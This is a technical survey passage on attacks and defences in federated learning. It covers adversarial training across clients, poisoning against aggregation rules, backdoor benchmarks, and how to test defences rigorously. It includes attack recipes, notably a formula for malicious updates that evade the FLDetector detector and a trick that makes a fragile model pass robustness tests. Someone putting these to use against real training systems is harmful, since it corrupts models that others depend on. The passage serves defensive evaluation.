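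Hong and colleagues divided five digit datasets among 50 clients. Training only 20% of the clients adversarially, instead of all of them, reduced computation by about 60% and lowered robust accuracy from 62% to 56%. On larger and more varied images, the same change lowered robust accuracy from 36% to 28%.

These experiments varied image style but not the mix of labels. When Chen and colleagues tested FedRBN on CIFAR-10 with skewed labels, it scored 21% under AutoAttack, slightly below plain adversarial training. The robustness gained from low-compute methods of this kind therefore seems to depend on how the clients differ.

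### Giving clients different models

Adversarial training helps much less against another client than against an outsider, because the client can run PGD on the hardened model itself. Kim and colleagues therefore gave each client a different model. They started from FedEM, in which clients jointly train several models and each client uses its own weighted mixture of them, and added adversarial training to make pFedDef. These are their results on CIFAR-10 with three component models:

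| Training | Clean | Attack by another client | Attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| Each client alone | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| FedAvg with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| pFedDef | 66% | 48% | 62% |
| Each client alone, with adversarial training | 30% | 28% | 28% |

pFedDef gives up 14 points of clean accuracy to gain 18 points against other clients. Its protection relies on the attacker not knowing the victim's mixture. But every client receives all the component models, so with three components the attacker lacks only the victim's three mixing weights. Kim and colleagues tried averaging the perturbations from up to three colluding clients, and pFedDef held up well. A harder test would guess the victim's weights and run PGD on the resulting mixture.

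Differences in clients' data alone do not stop attacks from transferring between their models. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, attacked clients whose local training kept their models close to the global one. Even with skewed data, undefended models classified less than 1% of the attacked images correctly. Attacks transferred better between clients with similar mixes of classes, although the rank correlations were moderate, at a little over 0.4 and 0.5 on the two datasets. The paper's theorem is meant to explain this, but the printed formula adds up the differences between two clients' class shares before taking the absolute value, which always gives zero.

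Xiong and colleagues' defence combines adversarial training with a step that splits each image into components by singular value decomposition and learns how much of each to keep. It raised accuracy under transferred attacks from 46–48% to 54–57% with the larger of two networks on skewed CIFAR-10, but the gain on skewed street-number images was only 1 to 3 points. They did not test an attacker who runs PGD directly on the defended model.

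*Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* (2026) gives each client its own generator, which perturbs the network's internal representation of the input, and compares this with one generator shared by all clients. *SAFE* (2026), a system for brain-computer interfaces, trains on single-step FGSM attacks because its clients have little computing power.

### When poisoners attack adversarial training

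Most federated adversarial training assumes honest clients, as *Lorica* (2025) points out before adding malicious ones to its own threat model. Zizzo and colleagues had already shown why this matters. They ran ALIE, the attack that stays within the honest spread, against adversarial training with 51 clients, using the largest number of attackers that each rule is designed to tolerate:

| MNIST, with adversarial training | Attackers | Clean | Robust |
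|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 99% | 93% |
| Trimmed mean | 24 | 94% | 46% |
| Bulyan | 0 | 99% | 93% |
| Bulyan | 12 | 97% | 79% |

Under the trimmed mean, clean accuracy fell by 5 points and robust accuracy by 47, so a tester who measured only clean accuracy would miss the larger loss. The robust figures are the best that each run reached, and under the trimmed mean robustness soon fell further. The experiment shows that robustness can fail before clean accuracy does, but it doesn't show how few attackers this takes, because the attacker shares of 47% and 24% are far above what anyone expects among phones.

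Zizzo and colleagues' attack on Krum makes a fragile model look robust. The attacker trains a model with its raw scores divided by 100 before they become probabilities. Without that division, the scores are so far apart that the model is almost certain of every answer, and the gradient PGD needs nearly vanishes. The attacker changes only the layer with the fewest weights, which keeps the update close enough to the others for Krum to select it. On MNIST, the resulting model had 82% robust accuracy under ordinary PGD, but only 0.3% when the tester scaled the scores back down before computing gradients.

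*Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021) found certified methods to be an effective defence, but an adaptive attacker could build a model that passed certification on the server's examples and was still weak on other inputs. Using more certification examples limits this attack, because the attacker then has to make the model more robust to pass.

Conversely, robust aggregation may discard honest updates because adversarial training makes them unusual. Zizzo and colleagues' runs without attackers offer little support for this. The trimmed mean and Bulyan had slightly higher robust accuracy on MNIST than plain averaging, and Krum lost 9 points on MNIST but none on Fashion-MNIST. But all the clients in these runs had similar data and trained adversarially. In a system like FedRBN, where perhaps ten of 50 clients train adversarially, those ten may send the most unusual updates. A trimmed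 mean that drops the ten highest and ten lowest values of each parameter could then remove much of the robustness they contribute. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

The statistics that FedRBN shares also give a poisoner a new target. If one strong client's similarity score is 0.03 higher than another's, the server gives it 20 times the weight. A malicious client that imitates a victim's clean statistics could therefore supply nearly all of the victim's adversarial statistics. Hong and colleagues say that FedRBN can be combined with Byzantine-robust methods, but a rule that checks only the model's other parameters would not stop this attack.

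### Two kinds of robustness, tested separately

A perfect defence against poisoning would give the server the same model it would have trained with only honest clients. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on DBFAT, a federated CIFAR-10 model trained without attackers or defences had 86% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD attack, so excluding every poisoner does not prevent evasion. Forged updates can still corrupt a plain average of client updates, even when clients use adversarial training.

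Poisoning and adversarial examples overlap somewhat. When 10 of 40 clients scrambled their labels, Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the damage, perhaps because the model had learned to cope with abnormal data. Label scrambling is a weak attack, and the result does not extend to forged updates. Some backdoor attacks also use optimised triggers that are themselves adversarial perturbations.

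Surveys do not always distinguish clearly between robustness to poisoning and robustness to adversarial examples. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) defines robustness as resistance to Byzantine and backdoor attacks, so a high robustness ranking in its benchmark is not evidence that a method resists adversarial examples.

### Measuring robust accuracy

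The tester should attack the model that clients use, with full access to its parameters. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the same adversarially trained FedAvg model scored 77% against an outsider's attack and 30% against another client's attack. Differences in access also explain why published figures for CIFAR-10 with evenly mixed data and a perturbation budget of 8/255 vary so widely. Xiong and colleagues report 80% to 85% for their defence on one network under transferred attacks, while Zizzo and colleagues report 36% under direct PGD. If clients use personalised models, the tester should report results for both direct attacks on each victim's model and attacks crafted on other clients' models.

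One run of PGD is not enough to measure robustness. When Zizzo and colleagues used 100 steps and 40 random starting points on the handwriting data, robust accuracy dropped by a further 10% to 20%. AutoAttack is a better default. It includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so can break a model that only seems robust because its gradients are hidden. If the defence has an unusual component, such as a learned mask on the input, the tester should also write an attack that takes it into account.

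An evaluation that uses several attacks should report the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under *every* attack. Averaging accuracy over the attacks can greatly overstate robustness. If two attacks each fool the model on 30% of inputs, with no overlap, the average accuracy is 70%, but an attacker who can choose the better attack for each input reduces accuracy to 40%.

Robust accuracy is also meaningless without the perturbation budget and how it is measured. Kim and colleagues limit the total length (L2 norm) of the perturbation to 4.5 instead of limiting the change to each value. If the values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to shift all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.08, or 2.6 times the usual per-value limit of 8/255. Budgets can differ even when the dataset and type of limit are the same. On Fashion-MNIST, Zizzo and colleagues allow 0.15, while the DBFAT experiments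 allow 0.125.

Evaluations should report clean accuracy alongside every robust accuracy figure, because a model that ignores its input also loses little accuracy under attack. In Chen and colleagues' tests on street-number images with skewed labels, plain adversarial training reached about 20% accuracy both on clean images and under PGD. The attack barely lowered accuracy because the model had learned so little.

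The tester should also report clean and robust accuracy for each client. Zizzo and colleagues found that clients with lower clean accuracy also tended to have lower robust accuracy, so the average hides clients that do badly on both. *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* reports the lowest test accuracy of any client, which is useful to add if the tester computes it both on clean data and under attack.

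## Designing a test of a defence

A robustness result depends on the test as well as on the defence. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences, then re-tested trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover under different conditions to see which choices changed the result. Unless noted otherwise, 20% of the clients in their experiments forged updates. They consider most of the 50 papers too easy on the defence in at least one way:

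| Choice | What the papers did | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Relied on MNIST | About 30% |
| Data split | Gave clients identically distributed data | About 50% |
| Training algorithm | Used FedSGD, which converges slowly | About 40% |
| Attack | Used simple attacks, such as random noise or label flipping | About 40% |
| Scale | Tested the cross-device setting | Only 24% |

The MNIST figure is unclear. According to the abstract, these papers used only MNIST, but the paper's list shows MNIST in 35 of the 50 papers and as the only dataset in six.

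### Dataset

A weak defence can look strong on an easy dataset because the attack does little damage anyway. Khan and colleagues ran Fang's attack against trimmed mean while clients trained with FedAvg. Accuracy fell by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10 but by less than 1 point on MNIST, though elsewhere they report an MNIST drop from 98% to 96%. The damage also depends on the network. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment with a different network, the same attack lowered accuracy by 28 points, from 71% to 43%. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, point out that MNIST images of the same digit look alike and different digits are easy to tell apart, so MNIST results can overstate performance on harder images.

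FLDetector, which flags clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, made no mistakes on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, even after the testers slightly altered the images or labels. On FEMNIST, where each client's data comes from a different writer, it flagged nobody and so missed every attacker. This happens when the suspicion scores never form more than one cluster. Khan and colleagues attribute this to honest updates from different writers lying far apart, which lets malicious ones blend in.

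However, they did not run FEMNIST without the alterations. Zhang and colleagues, who designed FLDetector, had reported accurate detection on all three of their datasets, including FEMNIST, so it is unclear whether the alterations, the data or some other difference in the set-up caused the failure. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found that FLDetector often fails when clients' data differ, although that paper was promoting a rival method.

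FedRecover, which repairs a model after an attack, also did worse on harder data. On MNIST it raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, close to the original 92%. The repaired model was 11 points below the original on FEMNIST and 19 points below on CIFAR-10. It fell short on these two datasets even without an attack on the original training, so the loss comes partly from FedRecover's estimates of the clients' updates.

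A good test uses at least one harder image dataset, one dataset that is naturally divided by client, and data of the type the real system will handle. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, compared backdoor attacks on images, text and tables. On Texas100, a tabular dataset, the edge-case attack worked consistently, while DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin stayed weak. Several attacks did well on CIFAR-10 and on two text datasets. The tester should also name the dataset version, because reported sizes can differ. For FEMNIST, Khan and colleagues report 671,585 images and Nguyen and colleagues report 805,263.

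### Data split

Many defence papers use a split introduced by Fang and colleagues. It divides the clients into $C$ groups, one for each class. Group $i$ gets a share $b$ of the examples of class $i$ and $(1-b)/(C-1)$ of the examples of every other class. (Khan and colleagues print $b/(C-1)$, which would assign more data than exists.) With ten classes, $b=0.1$ gives every client the same mix of classes. At higher values the groups differ, but clients within a group still have similar data and all clients have about the same amount. A Dirichlet split varies both the mix of classes and the amount of data from client to client, as real datasets do.

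Khan and colleagues compared the two splits on Fashion-MNIST, using trimmed mean and Fang's attack:

| Split | No attack | Under attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang, $b=0.1$ | 89% | 84% | 5 points |
| Fang, $b=0.9$ | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.5$ | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.1$ | 86% | 59% | 27 points |

The amount of label skew does not explain the difference between the second and fourth rows. Two random examples from one client share a class 81% of the time with Fang's split at $b=0.9$, and about 55% of the time with the Dirichlet split at $\alpha=0.1$, if Khan and colleagues divided the data class by class, as their uneven client sizes suggest. Fang's split is therefore more skewed by this measure, yet the attack did a third as much damage under it. This fits Khan and colleagues' explanation that groups of similar clients keep the honest updates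 close together, so a malicious update can't differ as much from them without standing out.

The table also shows why a run without attackers provides little evidence about robustness. The two Dirichlet splits differ by 2 points without an attack and by 21 points under attack.

### Training algorithm

An algorithm that converges in fewer rounds gives attackers less time to do damage. In the original FedRecover experiments on MNIST, clients trained with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, and Fang's attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues used FedAvg and reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the attack lowered accuracy only to 96%. They conclude that FedAvg is more resilient. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they chose the FedAvg settings carefully but kept the FedSGD settings close to those of earlier papers. A test should use the same algorithm as the real system and tune it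 properly.

Some defences also assume a particular algorithm. Zhang and colleagues derived FLDetector's prediction for clients that take a single gradient step per round, as in FedSGD. Testing it with FedAvg goes beyond that derivation but is still worthwhile, because most real systems use FedAvg.

Fast training also raises the bar for a repair method, since the operator could simply start again. With $T_w$ warm-up rounds, a correction every $T_c$ rounds and $T_f$ final rounds, the number of FedRecover's $T$ rounds that need real updates from clients is at least

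$$T_w + \frac{T-T_w-T_f}{T_c} + T_f$$

For example, with 200 rounds, 20 warm-up rounds, a correction every ten rounds and two final rounds, FedRecover requires about 40 rounds of work from clients. It also has to store past updates, which took about 200 GB for a slow MNIST run. On FEMNIST, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy with about 40 rounds of client work, while training from scratch without the attackers for 40 rounds reached about 80%. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with FedAvg, both methods recovered fully. A test of any repair method should therefore compare it with retraining that uses the same number of client updates.

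### Scale

Khan and colleagues tested a large system with StackOverflow, a dataset of posts by 342,477 users of a programming forum. The model predicts the next word, and the server samples 50 users in each of 1,500 rounds. Fang's attack did serious damage to plain averaging when 20% of users were malicious, but had no effect when the share was small.

Khan and colleagues say in one place that plain averaging is unaffected when that small share is below 5%, and in another that the limit is 2%. They plot results for shares of 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, so the two statements disagree only about 2%. The safe reading is that the attack had no visible effect at 0.1% and 1%. But the plot's accuracy scale ends at 25%, because predicting the next word is hard, so a one-point loss would be a larger fraction of this model's accuracy than of an MNIST model's.

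Chen and colleagues calculate how strong an assumption it is to place attackers in chosen rounds of a simulation instead of sampling them at random. If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random each round, 71 would have to be malicious for a round to include at least four attackers 99% of the time. They also put the chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds at 0.001%, but that is the chance that one particular client is picked in all five. With ten attackers among the 100 clients, there is a 13% chance that each of the five rounds includes at least one attacker.

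In their own experiments, they sampled clients at random, limited attackers to between 1% and 10% of clients, and gave clients skewed data, slow devices and unreliable connections. Backdoors became weaker and less stable than under ideal conditions, though several remained strong on images and text. Because these conditions changed together, the results do not show how much random sampling contributed. A tester can measure this by changing one condition at a time.

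### An attack fitted to the defence

The choice of attack can matter as much as the choice of data. A model trained with trimmed mean on the most skewed Dirichlet split had 59% accuracy under Fang's attack and 51% under the stronger tailored attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr.

For the attack that the tester has to write against a new defence, Khan and colleagues' attack on FLDetector is a useful model. FLDetector scores clients by how far their updates lie from the server's predictions, so the attacker sends exactly what the server will predict, plus a push $P$:

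$$g_{mal}^{\,t} = g_{mal}^{\,t-1} + \hat H^t (w_t-w_{t-1}) + P^t$$

The first two terms cancel when the server subtracts its prediction, so the distance is simply $\lVert P^t\rVert$, which the attacker controls.

The attacker then has to decide how large the push can be. Honest clients also differ from their predictions, because the server only estimates the Hessian $\hat H^t$. The attacker measures this error for all $n$ clients and uses the average as the size of its push:

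$$P^t = \frac{D}{\lVert D\rVert}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lVert \hat g_k^{\,t}-g_k^{\,t}\rVert$$

Here $\hat g_k^{\,t}$ is the predicted update for client $k$ and $g_k^{\,t}$ is the real one. $D$ is a harmful direction, chosen from the same three options as in MinMax. A malicious client now looks as suspicious as an average honest one. If the server still splits the clients into two groups, it will often flag honest clients whose updates were hard to predict.

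The attack needs a lot of knowledge. A client that takes part in every round can work out $\hat H^t$ from the sequence of global models if it knows the learning rate and the server's window of past rounds. Computing the average error requires every client's update, which a real attacker would have to estimate from the clients it controls.

Khan and colleagues tried 32 combinations of dataset, algorithm and attacker share. At least some attackers escaped detection in 30 of them, and all the attackers did in 20. Eight of those 20 were on FEMNIST, where FLDetector had missed every attacker even without this attack. Zhang and colleagues had designed attacks against their own defence, FLDetector, and reported that it withstood them. Surviving one adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence will survive another, particularly when the defence's inventors designed the first.

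The re-test is also incomplete, because it reports how many attackers escaped detection but not how much accuracy they destroyed. An update with no push would also escape, and would do little harm. There is reason to expect damage, since each prediction starts from the attacker's *previous malicious update*. If the attacker pushes in the same direction for 50 rounds, its update contains 50 pushes, although its score reflects at most one at a time. A size limit might stop an update that large. A tester should report both escape and damage, and run the attack against the full defence, including any aggregation rule that follows the detector.

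The same method works for other defences. The tester writes down the quantity the server checks, works out which updates keep it at a normal value, and searches among those for the most harmful one.

### Accuracy metrics

A test of untargeted attacks needs four runs: plain averaging and the defence, each with and without the attack. Most operators would otherwise use plain averaging. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms and simulators, only three of which offer a robust aggregation rule.

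**Accuracy without an attack** shows how much accuracy the defence loses when nobody attacks. **Accuracy under attack** shows how good the operator's model is after an attack. The difference between them is the accuracy drop, which *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (2022) reports because models that start from different accuracies are hard to compare by accuracy under attack alone. But the drop can also mislead. Suppose plain averaging reaches 90% without an attack and 50% under it. A defence that goes from 84% to 80% has a smaller drop than one that goes from 90% to 84%, but the second gives a better model both with and without the attack. The tester should therefore report accuracy with and without the attack for both plain averaging and the defence.

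Accuracy also fluctuates from round to round, and scoring each run by its best round hides damage that comes later. Averaging over a fixed number of final rounds is better. *Revisiting Weighted Aggregation in Federated Learning with Neural Networks* (2023) averages over the last ten of 200 rounds. The average can still hide low accuracy on some clients and classes, so the tester should also save the accuracy for each client and class.

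### Backdoor metrics

The **attack success rate** is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. The test set should leave out inputs that already belong to that class. Otherwise, with ten balanced classes, a model with no backdoor would score about 10% by classifying those inputs correctly.

Papers usually report this rate for the final round, which may happen to be a peak or a trough. Chen and colleagues recommend the mean and spread over the last tenth of training. If $A_t$ is the success rate in round $t$ and $K$ is the number of final rounds, these are

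$$\bar A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=T-K+1}^{T} A_t, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=T-K+1}^{T}(A_t-\bar A)^2}$$

(Their printed formula adds up one round too many, so in a 200-round run it would turn a constant success rate of 100% into 105%.) They also report ordinary accuracy over the same rounds, which matters because a drop in accuracy can reveal an attack. On a dataset of shopping records, DBA reached a high success rate at one attacker share, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same time, so an operator would have noticed.

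To measure **backdoor lifespan**, the tester has to stop the attackers well before training ends and state the success rate below which the backdoor counts as gone, usually 50%. If the backdoor still works in the last round, the tester should report the lifespan as "at least" the number of rounds since the attackers stopped.

### Detector metrics

Evaluating a defence that removes clients requires three more figures. **Recall** is the share of attackers it catches, **precision** is the share of flagged clients that are attackers, and the **false alarm rate** is the share of honest clients it flags. Overall detection accuracy is a poor substitute, because a detector that never flags anyone is 95% accurate when 5% of clients are malicious.

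The adaptive attack results show why all three matter. On Fashion-MNIST with FedSGD and 20 attackers among 100 clients, FLDetector caught 70% of the attackers but also flagged 62% of the honest clients. It removed 14 attackers and about 50 honest clients, a precision of 22%, and the attackers' share of the remaining clients fell only from 20% to 17%. On MNIST it caught no attackers and flagged 45% of the honest clients, so the attackers' share rose to 31%.

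Such mistakes affect any defence that relies on the detector. Khan and colleagues ran FedRecover on FEMNIST with a list of suspected attackers that missed 30% of the real attackers and wrongly included 30% of the honest clients. The repaired model reached 67% accuracy, compared with 66% for the attacked model and 82% without an attack. Doubling the warm-up rounds to 20 raised the repaired model's accuracy only to 70%.

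The tester should also measure false alarms when there are no attackers, since an operator will probably run the detector in that condition most of the time. According to *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, existing detectors wrongly flag honest clients especially often when targeted and untargeted attacks happen together, so a combined attack is also worth testing.

### Seeds and variance

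Two runs of the same experiment differ because of chance. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) lists the main sources of this variation: how the data is divided, which clients the server samples, the order of the training examples and the initial model. It repeats each setting with five random seeds. A poisoning test should also vary which clients are malicious.

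The differences between runs can be large. *Robust Training of Federated Models with Extremely Label Deficiency* (2024) trained models with three seeds and no attackers, on data with very few labels. The standard deviation of FedAvg's accuracy was 0.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.1 points on images of street numbers. With three independent runs per defence, the average accuracies of two defences would have to differ by about 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 11 points on the street-number images for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Khan and colleagues' tables give single values with no spread, so the large effects they report are more trustworthy than the small ones.

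When attackers are rare, the results also depend on how often the server happens to sample them. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server samples 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, about 8% of runs will contain no attack. Averaging those runs with the others hides how much damage an attack does when it happens, so the tester should report the number of attacked rounds in each run.

Testing defences under identical conditions reduces noise in the comparison. *Revisiting Weighted Aggregation* saves the initial model and the sequence of sampled clients and reuses them for every method. *FedHV* (2026) uses the same division of the data in all its runs, so its reported spread does not include variation between divisions.

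Two runs with the same seed can still sample different clients. A defence that adds noise draws extra random numbers, and if everything shares one generator, this changes which clients the server samples afterwards. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) avoids this by deriving a separate seed for each source of randomness from one master seed. *BlazeFL* (2026), a simulator, gives every client its own stream of random numbers, and produced identical results whether 1 or 64 clients ran in parallel.

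### Tuning budgets

A new defence often outperforms its rivals partly because its inventors tuned it more carefully. Published settings do not always help. Khan and colleagues, for example, could not reach FedRecover's reported accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with the published learning rate and had to use one ten times as high. Each defence should get the same number of tuning trials, and so should each attack.

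Tuning on a single seed favours settings that happen to do well on that seed. The SplitFed study fixed one seed and tried three learning rates, three momentum values and three batch sizes, which makes 27 combinations if it tried them all. If 27 settings were equally good and results varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best one would appear about 3 points better than average. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) acknowledges a mild version of this bias, because it chose some settings on one seed and then included that seed in the reported results. Choosing settings on some seeds and reporting results on others removes the bias. The same problem and remedy apply to picking the most damaging attack.

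The tester should also tune a defence on data kept separate from the test data. Khan and colleagues divided each client's data into training, test and validation sets in the ratio 10:1:1, tuned on the clients' combined validation data and reported accuracy on the test data. The tester should not tune a defence against the attack used in the final test, because a real operator won't know which attack is coming.

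### Checklist

1. State the threat model, including the attackers' share of *selected* clients. Test a realistic share and a pessimistic one.
2. Use at least one dataset harder than MNIST and one with natural clients. Name the version and the network.
3. Give the formula for the data split as well as its parameter, and test more than one level of skew.
4. Use the training algorithm of the intended system, tuned to a competitive accuracy.
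5. Match the intended number of clients and sample them at random. Check that the defence has the information it needs at that scale.
6. Run plain averaging and the defence, each with and without attackers. For a repair method, add retraining at equal cost.
7. Include strong published attacks and one written against this defence. Confirm that each attack harms an undefended model or, if it exploits the defence itself, that it does harm when it gets through.
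8. Average accuracy and attack success over a fixed number of final rounds, and measure lifespan after the attackers stop.
9. For a detector, report recall, precision and false alarms, including false alarms without attackers.
10. Give every defence and attack the same tuning budget, on validation data and on seeds that the final results do not use.
11. Repeat each setting with at least five seeds under paired conditions, and report the spread. Add seeds if the difference of interest is smaller than the noise.
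12. Report the result under the most damaging attack, and publish the code, the seeds and every client's accuracy.

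## What independent benchmarks found

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks, competing defences and settings for its first test. Two benchmarks instead run many published methods under the same conditions. FLPoison, by Zhang and colleagues, covers untargeted and targeted attacks, with every client taking part in every round. BackFed covers only backdoor attacks, but its server samples clients at random, which is closer to training on phones.

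### The design of FLPoison

Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two training algorithms and two data splits, for 2,040 combinations in total. They trained a small network on MNIST and a larger one, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, with data either evenly mixed or skewed ($\alpha=0.5$). The algorithms were FedSGD and what they call FedOpt, which with their settings is FedAvg with equal weights for all clients.

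Attackers controlled 24 of 50 clients on MNIST and 4 of 20 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST share exceeds what the proofs for Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan cover, while the CIFAR-10 share is within their limits. A difference in results between the two datasets may therefore come from the share of attackers rather than the images.

The published tables contain only averages, either over all defences or over all attacks of one type, which hide the worst case. A defence with 80% accuracy under all eight untargeted attacks gets the same average as one with 90% under seven and 10% under the eighth.

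### Untargeted attacks

These are the average accuracies under each attack, over all defences, algorithms and splits:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 71% |
| Gaussian noise | 67% | 50% |
| Sign flipping | 58% | 54% |
| ALIE | 58% | 70% |
| Inner product manipulation | 56% | 66% |
| Fang | 61% | 51% |
| MinMax | 60% | 66% |
| MinSum | 57% | 66% |
| Mimic | 94% | 66% |

Averaged across defences, pure noise did the most damage on CIFAR-10, slightly more than Fang's optimised attack. That average includes defences that fail completely against noise, so it doesn't show that noise is the best attack on a good defence. The result confirms that a test needs at least one crude attack.

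ALIE badly damaged the MNIST models but had little effect on the CIFAR-10 ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small perturbation that ALIE's formula produces on CIFAR-10, and recommend tuning it by hand. The perturbation is small because of the number of attackers, since the formula gives 1.43 standard deviations for 24 attackers among 50 clients but only 0.16 for 4 among 20.

The subtle attacks did far more damage when the data was skewed. On MNIST with FedSGD, average accuracy under MinSum fell from 88% with evenly mixed data to 26% with skewed data, and under ALIE it fell from 89% to 32%. Without an attack, the same change in the data lowered accuracy by only 3 points.

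Zhang and colleagues also write that every untargeted attack does more harm under FedSGD than under FedAvg, but their figures include clear exceptions. With evenly mixed MNIST data, the ALIE attack left accuracy at 89% under FedSGD and 53% under FedAvg.

### Targeted attacks and defences

For targeted attacks, the table gives the average success rate:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch trigger (BadNets) | 73% | 74% |
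| Model replacement | 58% | 57% |
| DBA (split trigger) | 40% | 63% |
| Edge-case backdoor | 60% | 41% |
| Neurotoxin | 52% | 26% |
| Targeted label flipping | 27% | 9% |
| AlterMin, which alternates between training for the backdoor and for stealth | 43% | 5% |

The simplest backdoor ranked first on both datasets. It also left average MNIST accuracy at 94%, while model replacement cut it to 70%, a drop an operator would notice. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning, since the elaborate attacks have several settings that need adjusting for each dataset and algorithm. On evenly mixed MNIST data, for example, Neurotoxin succeeded 15% of the time with FedSGD and 75% with FedAvg, where attackers have several local passes to plant the backdoor.

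The next table compares the main defences. Higher accuracy and lower attack success are better.

| Defence | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62% | 57% | 77% | 58% |
| Median | 73% | 69% | 42% | 55% |
| Trimmed mean | 59% | 62% | 69% | 62% |
| Geometric median | 60% | 67% | 63% | 52% |
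| Krum | 58% | 60% | 29% | 9% |
| Multi-Krum | 57% | 65% | 33% | 9% |
| Bulyan | 56% | 63% | 28% | 11% |
| Bucketing with Krum | 39% | 41% | 81% | 63% |
| Norm clipping | 78% | 65% | 76% | 55% |
| FLTrust | 92% | 72% | 19% | 46% |
| DnC | 83% | 70% | 53% | 18% |
| FLAME | 77% | 67% | 22% | 18% |

FLTrust resisted untargeted attacks best, but its server had clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data. With skewed data, it was the only defence to average around 80% or more on these attacks; the next best averaged about 66%. Nearly half of the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded against it. DnC did almost as well on CIFAR-10 without any clean data. It finds the direction in which updates vary most and drops the updates that lie furthest along it.

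Multi-Krum nearly eliminated targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 but did worse than a plain average against untargeted attacks on MNIST. The share of clients controlled by attackers probably explains much of this difference. In a separate MNIST test, raising that share from 10% to 48% lowered Krum's accuracy by about 35 points, FLAME's by about 20, and FLTrust's and DnC's by only about 1.

The bucketing result looks wrong. Bucketing reached only 48% accuracy on MNIST under targeted attacks, compared with 90% for plain averaging. Karimireddy and colleagues had found that bucketing improved Krum on skewed data, so the benchmark's settings or code may have caused the low score.

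Zhang and colleagues rank defences against targeted attacks by adding the share of normal accuracy that each defence preserves to the share of attacks that fail. The maximum score is 2, and the best defences, FLAME and Multi-Krum, score about 1.75. Defences with very different failures can get the same score. A defence that halves accuracy and stops every backdoor scores 1.5, and so does one that preserves accuracy but lets half of the backdoors through.

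### Backdoors under random sampling

The *BackFed* experiments on CIFAR-10 use 100 clients with skewed data ($\alpha=0.5$), and the server samples ten of them per round. Ten clients are malicious, so a round has one attacker on average, and about a third of rounds have none. The attack starts after the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training. Other experiments use FEMNIST, with 3,550 writers and 30 sampled per round. The server has no clean data, which rules out FLTrust.

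The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 from the 2025 version, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. In the final column, the attackers send scaled updates in a single round.

| Defence | Fixed patch | DBA | Edge-case | A3FL | IBA | Fixed patch, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58% | 38% | 47% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Median | 60% | 16% | 51% | 99% | 100% | 50% |
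| Geometric median | 81% | 62% | 54% | 99% | 100% | 23% |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 42% | 57% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Krum | 5% | 2% | 33% | 32% | 100% | 76% |
| Robust learning rate | 11% | 23% | 3% | 65% | 61% | 0% |
| Norm clipping | 49% | 10% | 47% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Multi-Krum | 12% | 3% | 35% | 61% | 100% | not given |
| FLAME | 84% | 50% | 58% | 100% | 100% | not given |

Krum and the trimmed mean have opposite weaknesses. The trimmed mean easily stops one enormous update but lets small, repeated poisoning through. Krum usually rejects the repeated attacker, but in a single-round attack, several similar scaled updates can look like the centre of the group, and Krum then adopts one of them whole. It isn't clear how severe this test was, because ten attackers would fill an entire round of ten clients, yet *BackFed*'s explanation assumes that honest updates are present. On FEMNIST, Krum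 stopped the single-round attack, which had a success rate of 0.6%.

Oddly, the trimmed mean did worse than no defence against the fixed patch. The server learning rate may be part of the reason. *BackFed* sets it to 0.1 for every method that has one, and when the server takes small steps, a backdoor enters the model slowly and also fades slowly. Consistent with this, the backdoor lasted 263 rounds under the plain average and 20 under the trimmed mean. If the trimmed mean took full steps, the test partly compared step sizes and not only defences. The 2025 version of *BackFed* recommends a higher rate, of 0.4 to 0.6.

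The robust learning rate has some of the lowest figures in the table, but they make it look better than it is. On CIFAR-10, each of the five repeated attacks reached 100% at some point, and the edge-case backdoor lasted 133 rounds after the attackers stopped. On FEMNIST, the defence held the fixed patch to 0.2%, but a model trained from scratch with it reached only 28% accuracy even without attackers, compared with 75% for the plain average and 68% for Krum.

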